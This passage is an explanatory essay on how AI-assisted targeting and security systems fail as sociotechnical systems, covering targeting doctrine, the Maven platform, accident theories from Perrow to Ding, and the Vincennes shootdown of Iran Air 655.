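# How AI fails inside military and security institutions, and what that means for relying on it

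## What a sociotechnical system is, and where AI sits in security decisions

Armed forces and security agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to search imagery, rank possible targets, translate intercepted speech and watch computer networks for intruders. In most of these uses, the software passes its output to people who consult other databases, follow orders and legal rules, and usually have a deadline. This is a sociotechnical system: people, technology, rules and organisations that produce a result together, so examining only one of them cannot explain the result. A commander who wants to know whether a strike will hit the right building therefore needs to know more than the model's accuracy.

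The idea of a sociotechnical system comes from British coal mining. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981) recalls studying a Yorkshire seam for London's Tavistock Institute with Ken Bamforth, a former miner. Small groups on the seam ran their own shifts, with high output and few accidents. Elsewhere in the same pit, where mechanised mining gave each man a single task and left coordination to supervisors, the industry's usual troubles persisted. Their study, published in 1951, led to the claim that output and job satisfaction depend on the fit between people and equipment.

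In *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, Kudina and van de Poel (2024) start with three building blocks of such systems, taken from earlier philosophy of technology: technologies, human agents and institutions, meaning written or habitual rules rather than organisations. Their example is a government agency that uses an algorithm to find welfare fraud. Whether the agency treats people fairly depends partly on the algorithm, but also on whether a civil servant may depart from its advice, whether the agency cares more about catching fraud or avoiding false accusations, and whether a citizen can appeal. Similar questions arise in the military, such as whether an analyst may reject a target that the software proposes, and what happens to her if she rejects many. Kudina and van de Poel add two building blocks specific to AI, which are artificial agents that adapt to their surroundings without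 having intentions, and technical rules that govern how those agents interact. These additions fit software that keeps learning in use better than a model that its developers freeze between updates, which is closer to ordinary machinery.

Mitt Regan, a law professor at Georgetown University, applies the idea to weapons in the Lieber Institute's *Military AI as Sociotechnical Systems* (2025). He lists factors that affect whether AI-assisted targeting harms civilians: the features a model uses to classify someone as a militant, the minimum acceptable confidence score, how much current conditions differ from the training data, and whether an operator can tell when they differ too much. Different people determine these factors at different stages of the system's life, from the decision to build it, through testing and use, to its retirement.

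### Three ways to fail

Sometimes the model is wrong. Suppose developers train a vision model on desert footage, and after a snowfall it labels a water tanker as a missile launcher. The fault is in the model and its data, and more varied training images might fix it.

Sometimes a person misuses a correct output. Suppose the software correctly ranks twenty sites by military importance, but a tired officer mistakes the ranking for a measure of certainty and approves the top five without opening the imagery.

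A system can fail even when every part works as specified. Suppose a staff checks its targets against the list of protected sites at six each morning, as its procedure requires. At noon an aid agency reports that it has opened a clinic in an empty warehouse, and a clerk adds the clinic to the list within the hour, as required. An aircraft hits the warehouse at three. The software listed a site that was a valid target at six, the officer approved a target that had passed its check, and the clerk met his deadline. An inspector who tested each of them separately would find no fault. The system failed because nobody was responsible for checking whether the list had changed in the nine hours between the morning check and the strike.

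Better software does not close this kind of gap and may widen it. If a new program lets the staff draw up fresh targets every hour, the check at six covers a smaller share of the day's strikes. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) draws on older sociotechnical research to make the general point that improving only the technical side tends to multiply interactions that nobody designed, including harmful ones. Real cases are rarely as easy to classify as invented ones, and much of the argument over the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is about which kind of failure it was.

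### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the series of steps from finding and checking a possible target to approving the strike, carrying it out and assessing the results. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a doctrine manual for all the US military services, divides the cycle into six phases, some of which may run at the same time.

In phase 1 the commander sets objectives, priorities and limits, and decides who else may approve targets. Every later ranking depends on these human decisions.

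In phase 2, target development, analysts break an adversary's capabilities into systems (such as air defence), then into components (such as radar sites), and then into individual targets, each with an electronic folder of intelligence. Software can pick out objects in imagery, match them with other reports and propose entries for the list of candidate targets.

The next two checks are vetting and validation. Target vetting checks that the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate, for example that a building is what the target folder describes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make vetting optional. A commander requests it from the intelligence agencies when he sees a high risk that the target is mischaracterised or has both civilian and military uses. The Joint Chiefs warn in the manual against vetting every target, because that would strain the agencies and take effort away from the risky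 cases. An unfavourable reply does not restrict the commander's authority to strike. In validation, a board or similar body checks whether the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. The board can apply all of these rules correctly and still approve a strike on a building that the folder misdescribes.

Validated targets go onto a joint target list, or onto a restricted list if conditions apply to them. A separate no-strike list covers protected sites such as hospitals, schools and places of worship. The services then nominate targets for a given period, and staff merge the nominations into one prioritised list. Software can draft the ranking, but the joint force commander approves the list.

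In phase 3, planners match weapons to targets. They were using mathematical models for this well before the current wave of AI. They enter the target's size, shape and hardness and the weapon's altitude and angle of fall, and the model predicts the effect. Trained and certified staff normally estimate the harm to civilians and their property. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that such estimates hold only for the conditions assumed, and that small variations can make them inaccurate. In phase 4, commanders assign forces, and software can recommend a unit. In phase 5, the unit plans and carries out the mission. Software can draft the plan, including the direction of attack, but a person still gives the order to strike.

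In phase 6, assessment, analysts judge what the strike achieved and whether to repeat it. Software can read the damage reports and draft the next target list from them, so a mistaken report in phase 6 can become an input to phase 2.

The same six phases apply to deliberate targeting, where staff have time to plan, and dynamic targeting, which handles targets identified too late to include in the plan, usually within the current 24 hours. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general standards of intelligence in both, but acknowledge that staff may know a dynamic target in less detail when they strike it. Time-saving software is most attractive in dynamic targeting, where staff also have the least time to check its output.

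### Maven, and the difference between advice and autonomy

The Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir builds for the US military, covers much of this cycle in one program. It began in 2017 as Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to sort drone footage by computer vision. By the account of Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it now takes in radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data, and merges them into a single picture of the battlefield. Its outputs include:

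- lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance
- the friendly unit best placed to strike each one
- courses of action, with direction of attack and munitions
- after a strike, a new target list that takes the damage reports into account.

Claude, a language model from Anthropic, became part of the system in late 2024, and commanders have since been able to request lists based on their own criteria. Klare reports that Anthropic has now lost that role because it refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and that OpenAI and other firms are replacing it.

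Much of this description comes from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who gave it at Palantir's own conference. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) complains that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without scrutiny. Stanley's account is good evidence of what the designers intend Maven to do, but tests and records of use are needed to judge how well Maven does it.

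Maven is a decision support system, software that sorts information or recommends actions while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon can select and engage a target without human input at the time. The same vision model could be used in either, and the difference is whether a person or the machine takes the last step. Wood and colleagues further divide decision support into software that processes intelligence and software that nominates targets. Both can misidentify the same truck, but a nomination leads more directly to a killing, and it lets an officer hand some of the moral work of choosing to the software.

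Diplomats have given autonomous weapons most of their attention. Regan points out in the Lieber Institute article that United Nations talks on a weapons protocol deal only with lethal autonomous systems. A General Assembly resolution of December 2024 addresses military AI more broadly, but it calls for states' views on everything except those systems, so the two discussions are separate. Regan expects the larger risks of the next several years to come from weapons that are not fully autonomous, which is a reason to examine closely the people around the software.

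### The people around the software

Targeting was already a collective job before AI. The U.S. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, describes it as a command function that belongs to no single specialty. Commanders set aims and give approval. Intelligence analysts build the case for a target, operators contribute experience of carrying out strikes, and military lawyers advise on the law of war and the rules of engagement.

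AI adds the developers who build the models and the integrators who fit them into an existing organisation. Müller and colleagues give most of their article to the integrators because almost nobody else focuses on them. They observe that when something goes wrong, people tend to blame either a design fault or user error and overlook the integrators. Their historical example is the aircraft carrier. Ships and aeroplanes both existed by 1903, but no pilot landed on a moving ship until 1917, and carriers became practical after somebody worked out how to stop a landing plane with ropes and weights. The inventors of this arrestor gear were integrators. They had to make ships and aeroplanes work together while satisfying aircraft engineers, pilots and naval captains.

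The job is less visible with targeting software. Somebody has to decide which databases feed the platform, how often they refresh, and how a confidence score looks on the screen. It would be an integrator's job to find the nine-hour gap between the protected-sites check and the strike on the clinic. In the US military this role seems to fall mainly to Stanley's office, though the services and intelligence agencies also have their own integrators.

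Müller and colleagues see two obstacles to doing the integrator's job well. The first is that developers often know little about military affairs and users little about the technology, so an integrator has to understand both groups while they barely understand each other. The second is rank. A contractor who thinks a general's preferred use of a tool is unsafe may keep quiet, because he could lose the argument or the contract by objecting. They write about software that advises leaders on whether to go to war, and not all of their concerns apply equally to targeting. The problem of rank applies in full, but the worry that a handful of senior users is too few to test an interface on applies much less to a platform for whole staffs.

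These groups also need different explanations of the same output. A software engineer wants to know why the model produced a label. A commander deciding whether to field the system needs to know where it tends to fail, and an operator needs to know whether to believe this particular output. Regan concludes in the Lieber Institute article that a general demand for "explainable" AI is too coarse to be very useful.

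### The same chain in cyber defence

Defenders of computer networks work along a similar chain. Sensors on laptops, servers and network links record events, often millions a day. Detection software raises an alert when events resemble a known attack or depart from what it has learned is normal. In triage, an analyst decides which alerts are real and which are urgent, increasingly with an AI assistant that groups and summarises them. The response may be to cut a machine off from the network, lock an account or do nothing. This chain differs from targeting in two important ways. Organisations often let software carry out the response, because an intruder can move faster than an analyst can read. And the most common decision in triage is to dismiss an alert, so a wrong decision may go unnoticed until the intruder does some damage.

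### Words for reliance

Both chains usually have a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before it goes ahead. The phrase describes the person's formal authority, but not how long she has to decide, what she can see or whether she can refuse without trouble. Klare writes that officers "supposedly" review every target Maven proposes, and quotes Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House, who fears that approval could become a formality.

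Amaral's reason is automation bias, which means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, either by following wrong advice or by missing what the system does not flag. Klare uses the term more loosely to mean any growing reliance, but heavy reliance is not a bias if the system is accurate enough to justify it. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, rejecting automated advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative. Justified confidence falls between the two errors. It is trust that matches how well a system performs in the conditions where it is used.

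An invented case shows how the three terms depend on conditions. Suppose a program correctly identifies missile launchers in 90 of 100 desert images but only 60 of 100 snowy ones, and an analyst working without it gets 75 right in either setting. If she has to choose between the program's answer and her own, she should follow the program in the desert and herself in the snow. Following it in the snow would be automation bias, and overruling it in the desert would be algorithm aversion. To choose correctly, she needs to know the program's score in each setting, because an average of 75 across all images would not show the difference.

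## Theories of why complex security systems fail

In the invented clinic strike, the software, the officer and the clerk each did what their procedures required, and an aircraft still hit a protected building. Sociologists and engineers have argued since the 1980s about whether organisations can prevent such accidents, mostly in nuclear plants, on aircraft carriers and with nuclear weapons. More recent writers have extended the debate to military software and AI, and have added causes it had left out, such as the way armed forces buy software.

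### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In his encyclopaedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (about 2000), he attributes the meltdown to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading instrument readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

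In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow used this and other cases to argue that some systems' own structure makes accidents likely. He called these normal accidents and attributed them to interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot readily see. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier stage has this property. An assembly line does not, because a fault in the middle will not combine unexpectedly with a fault near the end. Tight coupling means that steps follow each other so quickly or rigidly that nobody can catch errors between them.

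Perrow placed dozens of systems on a chart of these two variables. A few of his entries show how it works:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, nuclear weapons, military early warning |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

Perrow calls some accidents "normal", meaning that they are inherent in the system, though he expects them to be rare. They happen in systems where small failures can combine in ways that baffle the operators and then spread before anyone understands them. A dam break doesn't fit this description because it is easy to understand, even though it can't be stopped once it starts. A university doesn't fit either, because although it is full of unplanned interactions, a dean can reverse a bad decision the next term.

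Organisations that run complex, tightly coupled systems face a dilemma about who should be in charge. Tight coupling favours central control, because there is no time to consult and only senior leaders can see the whole system, but complexity favours local control, because only the people close to a strange combination of small failures can make sense of it. Perrow doubts that an organisation can have both, and he found that risky systems usually favour central control.

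AI-assisted targeting is not on Perrow's chart, and its place would depend on how a force uses it. A deliberate strike that staff can postpone until tomorrow is fairly loosely coupled, while dynamic targeting is much more tightly coupled. A platform that merges many data feeds adds interactions, and if commanders use the time it saves to strike more often, that time is no longer available as slack.

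Where an accident could kill hundreds of people at once, Perrow wants society to abandon the system, shrink it, or redesign it with simpler interactions and more slack, because he does not think trying harder is enough.

He also applies the label sparingly. He thinks most accidents are component failures that someone could have prevented, including Chernobyl, the Challenger space shuttle and the Bhopal gas leak. These keep happening partly because investigators tend to have an interest in blaming the operators, which spares the organisation an overhaul. They also keep happening because investigators blame the conditions they find at the site of an accident, but nobody visits the plants that had the same conditions and no accident. This second criticism applies to most of the literature on military accidents, including some of the work below.

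### How safeguards fail together

Perrow's most useful warning is that added safeguards can themselves cause accidents. In 1966 the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan partly melted because a piece of zirconium, which engineers had installed as an extra safety feature, broke off and blocked the coolant. The engineers Dulac, Marais and Leveson cite this example in their critique of Perrow, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), where they accept this part of his argument.

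The most common safeguard is redundancy, a second part or person to catch what the first one misses. It works well when the two fail for unrelated reasons. In a common-cause failure, several safeguards fail at once because they depend on the same faulty input or condition. Dulac and colleagues describe an L-1011 airliner out of Miami that lost oil pressure in all three engines at once because mechanics had left the same seals off each one.

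Adding a second reviewer can help less when both reviewers rely on the same information. Suppose two officers check proposed targets one after the other, and each misses 10% of the errors. If they work from separate sources and their misses are independent, 1% of the errors (0.10 × 0.10) get past both, or 10 out of 1,000. But if both read the same record, and the errors they miss are the ones already in it, the second officer misses everything the first one missed. Then 10% get through, or 100 out of 1,000. If the second officer caught half of what the first one missed, 50 would get through.

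Checks can fail together at many points in the targeting cycle. An analyst, a validation board and a language model may all read the same target folder, so an error in the folder could mislead all three. A staff that counts them as three checks may have only one. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which compares past disasters with current AI practice, criticises organisations that multiply small failure probabilities together and then ignore the risk because the product is tiny. The multiplication is only valid if the failures are independent, and the supplier who asserts the probabilities may not know what else the customer has connected to the same database.

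Redundancy can also change how people behave. After the attacks of September 2001, when American officials wanted more guards at nuclear sites, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards might produce less security. An extra guard could be an insider who helps the attackers, which would be a common-cause failure. Each guard may slacken because others are on watch, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system as its managers added guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-cause failure. Because the simulated system was generic, the results show that the argument is coherent but not how often real guard forces behave this way.

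### High-reliability organisations

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley started from a different observation, which was that some organisations run dangerous technology for years with few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power grids. They called such a body a high-reliability organisation, and attributed its record to how it trains, reports and defers to expertise. With Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist, the school arrived at five principles. The computer scientist Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, summarises them for people who build AI:

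- Preoccupation with failure: staff study every error and near miss, and treat a long quiet spell as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.
- Reluctance to simplify: the organisation hires people of different backgrounds, so that somebody will offer a second interpretation of an odd event.
- Sensitivity to operations: a small group always keeps a full picture of the system and asks whether known inputs explain what it is doing.
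- Commitment to resilience: teams practise improvising together when something surprises them.
- Under-specification of structures: anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations, and news of a near miss goes to the whole organisation rather than up a fixed path.

If the school is right, accident rates should depend heavily on these practices, so two units with the same equipment but different practices should have different accident rates. Perrow would expect the equipment to matter more.

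The first of Dietterich's three lessons for AI is to build the principles into the whole team, both people and machines. The software should monitor its own behaviour for anomalies, detect when a task is outside its competence, and combine several different models so that an error in one is not critical. Combining models has limits, as the two-check calculation shows, because models trained on the same data may make the same mistakes.

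Dietterich's second lesson is to keep AI out of settings where the surrounding organisation cannot be highly reliable. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events and caught 234 wanted people, with 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of the alarms were false. He suggests that a control room could cope with this error rate if someone checked each alarm by hand and looked for patterns in the errors, but an officer with the same software in a body camera could not do that while facing a person he believes is armed.

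The third lesson is that AI should monitor the human team for overconfidence and complacency, and have the power to stop operations when it finds them. This conflicts with Perrow's warning, because a system that can halt a unit in combat is a new part that can fail at a bad moment.

Dulac and colleagues think the high-reliability school generalised from easy cases. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart and divide the sky into sectors so that they have time to correct mistakes. Aircraft carriers can delay or divert a landing. By Perrow's definitions these systems are neither tightly coupled nor very complex, so their good records do not contradict him. The school's researchers observed carriers in peacetime, when the main goal was to launch and land aircraft safely and few other goals competed with it. In war, a captain also has to weigh speed and the aims of the wider operation.

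Even the famous example of the junior sailor who can halt a landing on an aircraft carrier applies narrowly. The sailor can only abort, the conditions for aborting are simple, and the pilot can usually go round again. An analyst's right to halt a strike is similar when the target is a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow. But when the target is a launcher about to fire on friendly troops, halting the strike endangers those troops, so the analyst cannot treat it as the safe choice.

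Dulac and colleagues criticize Perrow almost as strongly, arguing that he reached his pessimism by treating redundancy as the only engineering remedy. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design, separate its parts, or fit an interlock that physically prevents a dangerous sequence. They can limit the damage without foreseeing every cause, as shipbuilders do with lifeboats. This seems the most practical advice in the debate for targeting software. A program that blocked a strike order until it had rechecked the protected-sites list would have saved the clinic, provided the list was available and correct.

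### Sagan's test, and whether anyone could refute Perrow

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan compared how well the two schools explained accidents and close calls in the American nuclear force, which he reconstructed from formerly classified archives. He concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better. According to Perrow, Sagan also added two causes to the theory: people in these organisations had limited attention and information, and units protected their own interests. As a result, training was often ineffective, and the organisations repeatedly failed to learn from accidents or drew the wrong lesson. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan denies that the organisations were incompetent. He thinks they did better than anyone should have expected, and that the problems reflect limits on how safe any organisation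 can be.

A high-reliability theorist can say that safeguards kept near misses from becoming an accidental nuclear war, while a follower of Perrow can say that it was luck. To decide between them, a historian has to find out what stopped each incident. The case supports the high-reliability school if a designed and rehearsed procedure stopped it, and Perrow if one officer happened to doubt the warning on his screen.

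The more general complaint is that nothing could refute normal accident theory, because its defenders can call any accident in a complex system normal and explain an absence of accidents by saying they are rare. Perrow has some answers. He does not count some famous disasters, such as Chernobyl, as normal accidents, though they would have helped his case. He also concedes that when the year 2000 computer bug made many systems fail, the failures stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. And he cites a 1999 study by Wolf and Berniker, which developed measures of complexity and coupling, tested them in the petroleum industry and found support for the theory.

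These answers rescue only part of Perrow's theory. The claim that an accident is inevitable has no time limit, so no safety record can be long enough to disprove it. The claim that more complex and tightly coupled systems have more accidents of this type can be tested, but only if somebody scores the systems before looking at their records. The dispute over aircraft carriers shows why the order matters. High-reliability researchers classified carriers as complex and tightly coupled, which made their safety evidence against Perrow, while Dulac and colleagues classified them as simple and loosely coupled and counted the same safety in his favor.

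### Accidents that begin with a contract

Both schools focus on how organisations operate a system. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) looks for earlier causes in how the military bought and developed the software. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps that found developers make 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions at the concept stage.

Ding's software development lifecycle theory concerns the "waterfall" method, the usual way of developing American military software. Officials write the requirements, contractors design and build to them, and operators try the result near the end. Ding identifies three ways this leads to accidents. Developers who rarely meet operators build confusing interfaces. They also miss hazards that any operator could have told them about, such as a habit of running a computer for days without restarting it. And by the time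 operators find a hazard in testing, the design is too expensive to change. An Army psychologist complained of an early interface for the Patriot air defence system, "An insect could land on it even and change the settings." The Army fielded it anyway, in part because it had already spent the money.

If this theory is right, investigators should find that somebody knew of the hazard years before the accident but could not get it fixed. The remedy is iterative development, in which operators use early versions and developers repeatedly revise them. Ding sees some promise in commercial firms, which have worked this way for years, but warns that feeding operators' experience back into off-the-shelf products may be too expensive.

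He chose cases that would be hard for his theory, since other scholars had already explained the Vincennes, Patriot and USS McCain accidents by complex technology or poorly trained crews. The cases also differ in contractor, setting and degree of complexity. All are American, because he needed archives and interviews. In each, he looked for evidence that only his theory would predict, namely a known hazard that came from the development process, had not made the system more complex, and would have remained even with better training. A novel interaction that no user could have foreseen would count against his theory, as would a crew error that ordinary training would have prevented. He concedes that one of the Patriot shootdowns fits Perrow's theory quite well.

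Ding does not fully address a weakness in his choice of cases. If most American military software was built with the waterfall method, then almost any accident will involve software built that way, which again raises Perrow's question about conditions A and B. To show that the method raises the risk, Ding would need examples of waterfall systems that ran safely and iterative ones that did not. If the two kinds had similar accident rates for similar work, that would seriously weaken his theory.

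Ding's one contrasting case is the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, when the US Air Force planned its flights with software from Kessel Run, its own development unit. Kessel Run works in short cycles with constant feedback from users. The software was not designed for so many flights and began to fail. Liaison officers told Kessel Run's engineers what the planners needed, and the engineers fixed it within 12 hours. The operation moved more than 120,000 people. Ding admits that this was a single mission, and that a planning error there would have done less harm than an error in a weapon. He also doubts that continuous updates suit nuclear command and control.

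### Why war removes what AI needs

Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, asks whether AI's success in business is a good guide to its success in war. He breaks a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Current AI makes prediction easier, where prediction means filling in missing information, such as tomorrow's weather or the label on an image. Judgment means deciding which outcomes matter. A forecast can put the chance of rain at 40%, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet. As prediction gets easier, good data and sound judgment become more valuable, and both depend on institutions such as shared standards, maintained databases and agreed goals. Commercial firms operate where courts, contracts and regulators keep these in place, whereas in war the enemy hides and lies, and people on the same side disagree about their goals.

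Lindsay then goes through eight conditions that favour machine learning, from a 2017 article by Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell:

- well-defined inputs and outputs
- large digital data sets
- clear goals and feedback
- no long chains of reasoning from background knowledge
- no need to explain the decision
- tolerance for error
- a task that does not change quickly
- no need for physical skill.

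He finds that tolerance for error is the only condition that is easier to meet in war, and that a hostage rescue does not meet even that one. He also finds it ironic that people hope AI will speed up war, because the faster a war changes, the less it resembles the training data.

He draws historical support from David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in 1985 from an advisory panel on President Reagan's missile defence programme. Parnas argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before the one time it had to work. He wrote that military software becomes reliable through repairs in the field, and that programmers had flown to ships by helicopter to make them. A nuclear attack lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

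Lindsay expects military AI to succeed where a task is already routine and rule-bound, as in logistics, personnel or intelligence analysis, and to disappoint where data are poor or goals disputed. He advises examining each task separately and asking whether institutions can supply the data and judgment it needs. He thinks armed forces that want AI will probably also make their procedures more bureaucratic to accommodate it, which will give them more complexity to manage.

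Language models reason better than they did in 2023, which weakens the condition about long chains of reasoning. The point about data still holds, because better reasoning does not supply a current record of a city under bombardment. Targeting is an awkward case for his theory. It is among the most bureaucratic things an armed force does, with its folders, lists and boards, so the theory would predict that software could take over much of the paperwork, while judging what a building is and whether to hit it would remain difficult. If analysts call a task "institutionalised" only after its automation has succeeded, the theory becomes as hard to refute as Perrow's. To avoid this, they would have to rate the data and the agreement on goals before the task is automated.

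### What past disasters suggest for AI

*Unsafe at any AUC*, by Kroll and colleagues, argues that AI developers treat performance scores as evidence of safety, when safety depends on the whole system of people, incentives and machines. AUC, or area under the curve, is a standard score for how well a model separates one category from another. The paper lists six lessons that developers have not learned: organisations misjudge risk, reward the wrong things, rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and push responsibility down to operators.

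Some of their examples have close parallels in military AI. Boeing told regulators that a subsystem in its 737 MAX was safe because it had worked in a military tanker, although the version in the new aircraft differed in important ways. People may be tempted to make the same argument for using a targeting model in one theatre because it did well in another. At Silicon Valley Bank, a stress test showed that rising interest rates could hurt the bank, and the bank responded by changing the assumptions in its model. Rates rose, and the bank failed about two and a half years after the change.

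Kroll and colleagues argue that disasters are not freak events, because people usually knew of the hazards beforehand. This puts them nearer to Ding than to Perrow, though whether a hazard counts as known can depend on how it is described. Three of the four failures at Three Mile Island had happened before, so somebody knew about each of those three, but perhaps nobody could have foreseen the combination. Chernobyl is even more disputed. Kroll and colleagues use it to show how components that work as designed can interact disastrously, while Perrow blames large, avoidable mistakes. The evidence from Kroll and colleagues is also selective, since they draw their list from disasters and do not count the organisations that rushed without causing one.

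They borrow much from the high-reliability school but doubt that an organisation can simply install a safety culture. An official critic achieves little without independence, access to information and influence over decisions. Before the Challenger launch, engineers warned repeatedly about the cold, and managers went ahead anyway. They think the way large internet companies keep their services running is a better model. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will accept, and when a service exceeds that limit, engineers can hold back new features. Managers can still overrule the engineers, but have to account for it afterwards. A military staff could similarly decide, before a campaign, the rate of misidentified targets at which it would stop using a program. The staff would have to find errors quickly enough to know the rate, which is difficult when the evidence is under rubble in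 enemy territory.

### One accident, several explanations

An investigator of the clinic strike would look for different evidence depending on which theory she followed. If she followed Perrow, she would count the links between the databases and measure the time between check and strike, then recommend fewer strikes or a longer pause. She would expect a hurried second check at noon to cause new confusion. A high-reliability researcher would ask whether the clerk who added the clinic knew that a strike was due nearby, and whether he could have stopped it. Ding would read the requirements document and the test reports to see whether an officer had asked for an automatic check at launch and when the contractor heard about it. Lindsay would ask whether aid agencies can keep reporting new clinics once the fighting starts. Kroll and colleagues would ask whether anyone had warned about the nine-hour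 gap earlier, and what happened to that person.

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and studying one strike would rarely show which mattered most. Comparing the units that use the software would show more. If they all had the same gap, however well they trained, the fault would probably lie in the design or the contract. If some had closed the gap themselves by phoning the clerk before each strike, the evidence would favor the high-reliability school.

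## Accident investigations from before machine learning

These theories can be tested on real accidents, which, unlike an invented strike, leave recordings and witnesses. Some of the best-documented accidents in military computing happened between 1979 and 2003, when engineers still wrote the rules in such systems by hand. They involve an American warship, Patriot missile batteries in the Iraq war, and the nuclear warning centres of both superpowers.

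### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian airlines shared with the Iranian military. The flight was 27 minutes late, and its route led towards the ship. Seven minutes after take-off, the Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, published as the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team compared the sailors' memories, second by second, with tapes from Aegis, the combat system that connects the ship's radar, computers and weapons.

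The first error concerned the aircraft's transponder. A ship can query an unknown aircraft by radio, and the transponder replies with a code. Only military aircraft use Mode II codes, while any aircraft can use Mode III. The Airbus was replying in Mode III with the code 6760. But about three minutes into the flight, the ship's identification supervisor saw the Mode II code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Fogarty's explanation is that the supervisor had selected the Airbus as it left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen followed the Airbus, but his equipment kept querying the area around the airport until he moved the setting by hand. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so a military aircraft on the ground there could have answered. The supervisor announced a possible F-14,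 and a crewmate typed that label onto the large screen.

Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the threat and deciding to fire, and the gunboats took up much of his attention. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell off the desks. An officer called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgment. He had planned to fire when the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles, but held off because the ship had picked up no signals from a fighter's radar. At about 15 miles the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, began reporting that the aircraft was losing height, and Rogers fired at 10 miles.

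The tapes contradict the crew's account on most of the points that mattered:

| | Ship's recording | What the crew reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Altitude at launch** | About 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| **Speed at launch** | About 385 knots | 445 knots |
| **Transponder** | Mode III, code 6760 only | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
| **Type of aircraft** | None from the sensors | F-14 |

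The Airbus did fall through 7,800 feet, but 33 seconds after the first missile hit it. This may explain what some of the ship's crew remembered, though it cannot explain why they reported a descent before the launch.

### What Aegis displayed

Fogarty's findings do not support the account of the shootdown in *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a paper mainly about an experiment with West Point cadets. The paper cites the shootdown as an example of the harm that algorithm aversion can do, and says that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output.

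Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the US Department of Defense report that nobody had ever advertised it as able to, and that the decision was still "a matter for human judgment". Radar operators could not tell how big a contact was, either. The Mode III code was consistent with an airliner but did not prove the contact was one, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes flew along commercial routes. People supplied both of the identities in the system. An operator entered the contact as "unknown, assumed enemy" before anyone mentioned an F-14.

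Aegis had the correct altitude, but Kahn and colleagues are wrong to claim more than that. Any operator who selected the aircraft could read its altitude as a number on a small display at his console. The large screens could not show current altitude, and to tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to compare two readings taken at different times. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. But the tapes did not record what Rogers and his two senior advisers were doing at their own consoles, so nobody can say which numbers their displays showed.

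Algorithm aversion also seems to be the wrong explanation. It requires somebody to reject the machine's advice, and the officer who advised Rogers on air threats never compared what he was passing on with the machine's data. He testified that he "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. General George Crist, who forwarded the report to Washington, observed that a glance at the console in front of this officer would have shown the aircraft climbing. The F-14 error began with a man who believed his equipment. Rogers habitually left the small displays to his operators because they were better trained to read them. He got most of his information by voice, over a crowded circuit, from people already convinced they were tracking a fighter.

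The track number is harder to settle. Aegis gives each aircraft a number, which operators use to call up its details. The Airbus began as 4474 and soon became 4131. In *Machine Failing*, Ding retells Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway's argument that the computer may have switched numbers automatically to match the one used by a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, and that 4474 then passed to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who still asked for 4474 would have got the altitude of that descending plane instead of the Airbus's.

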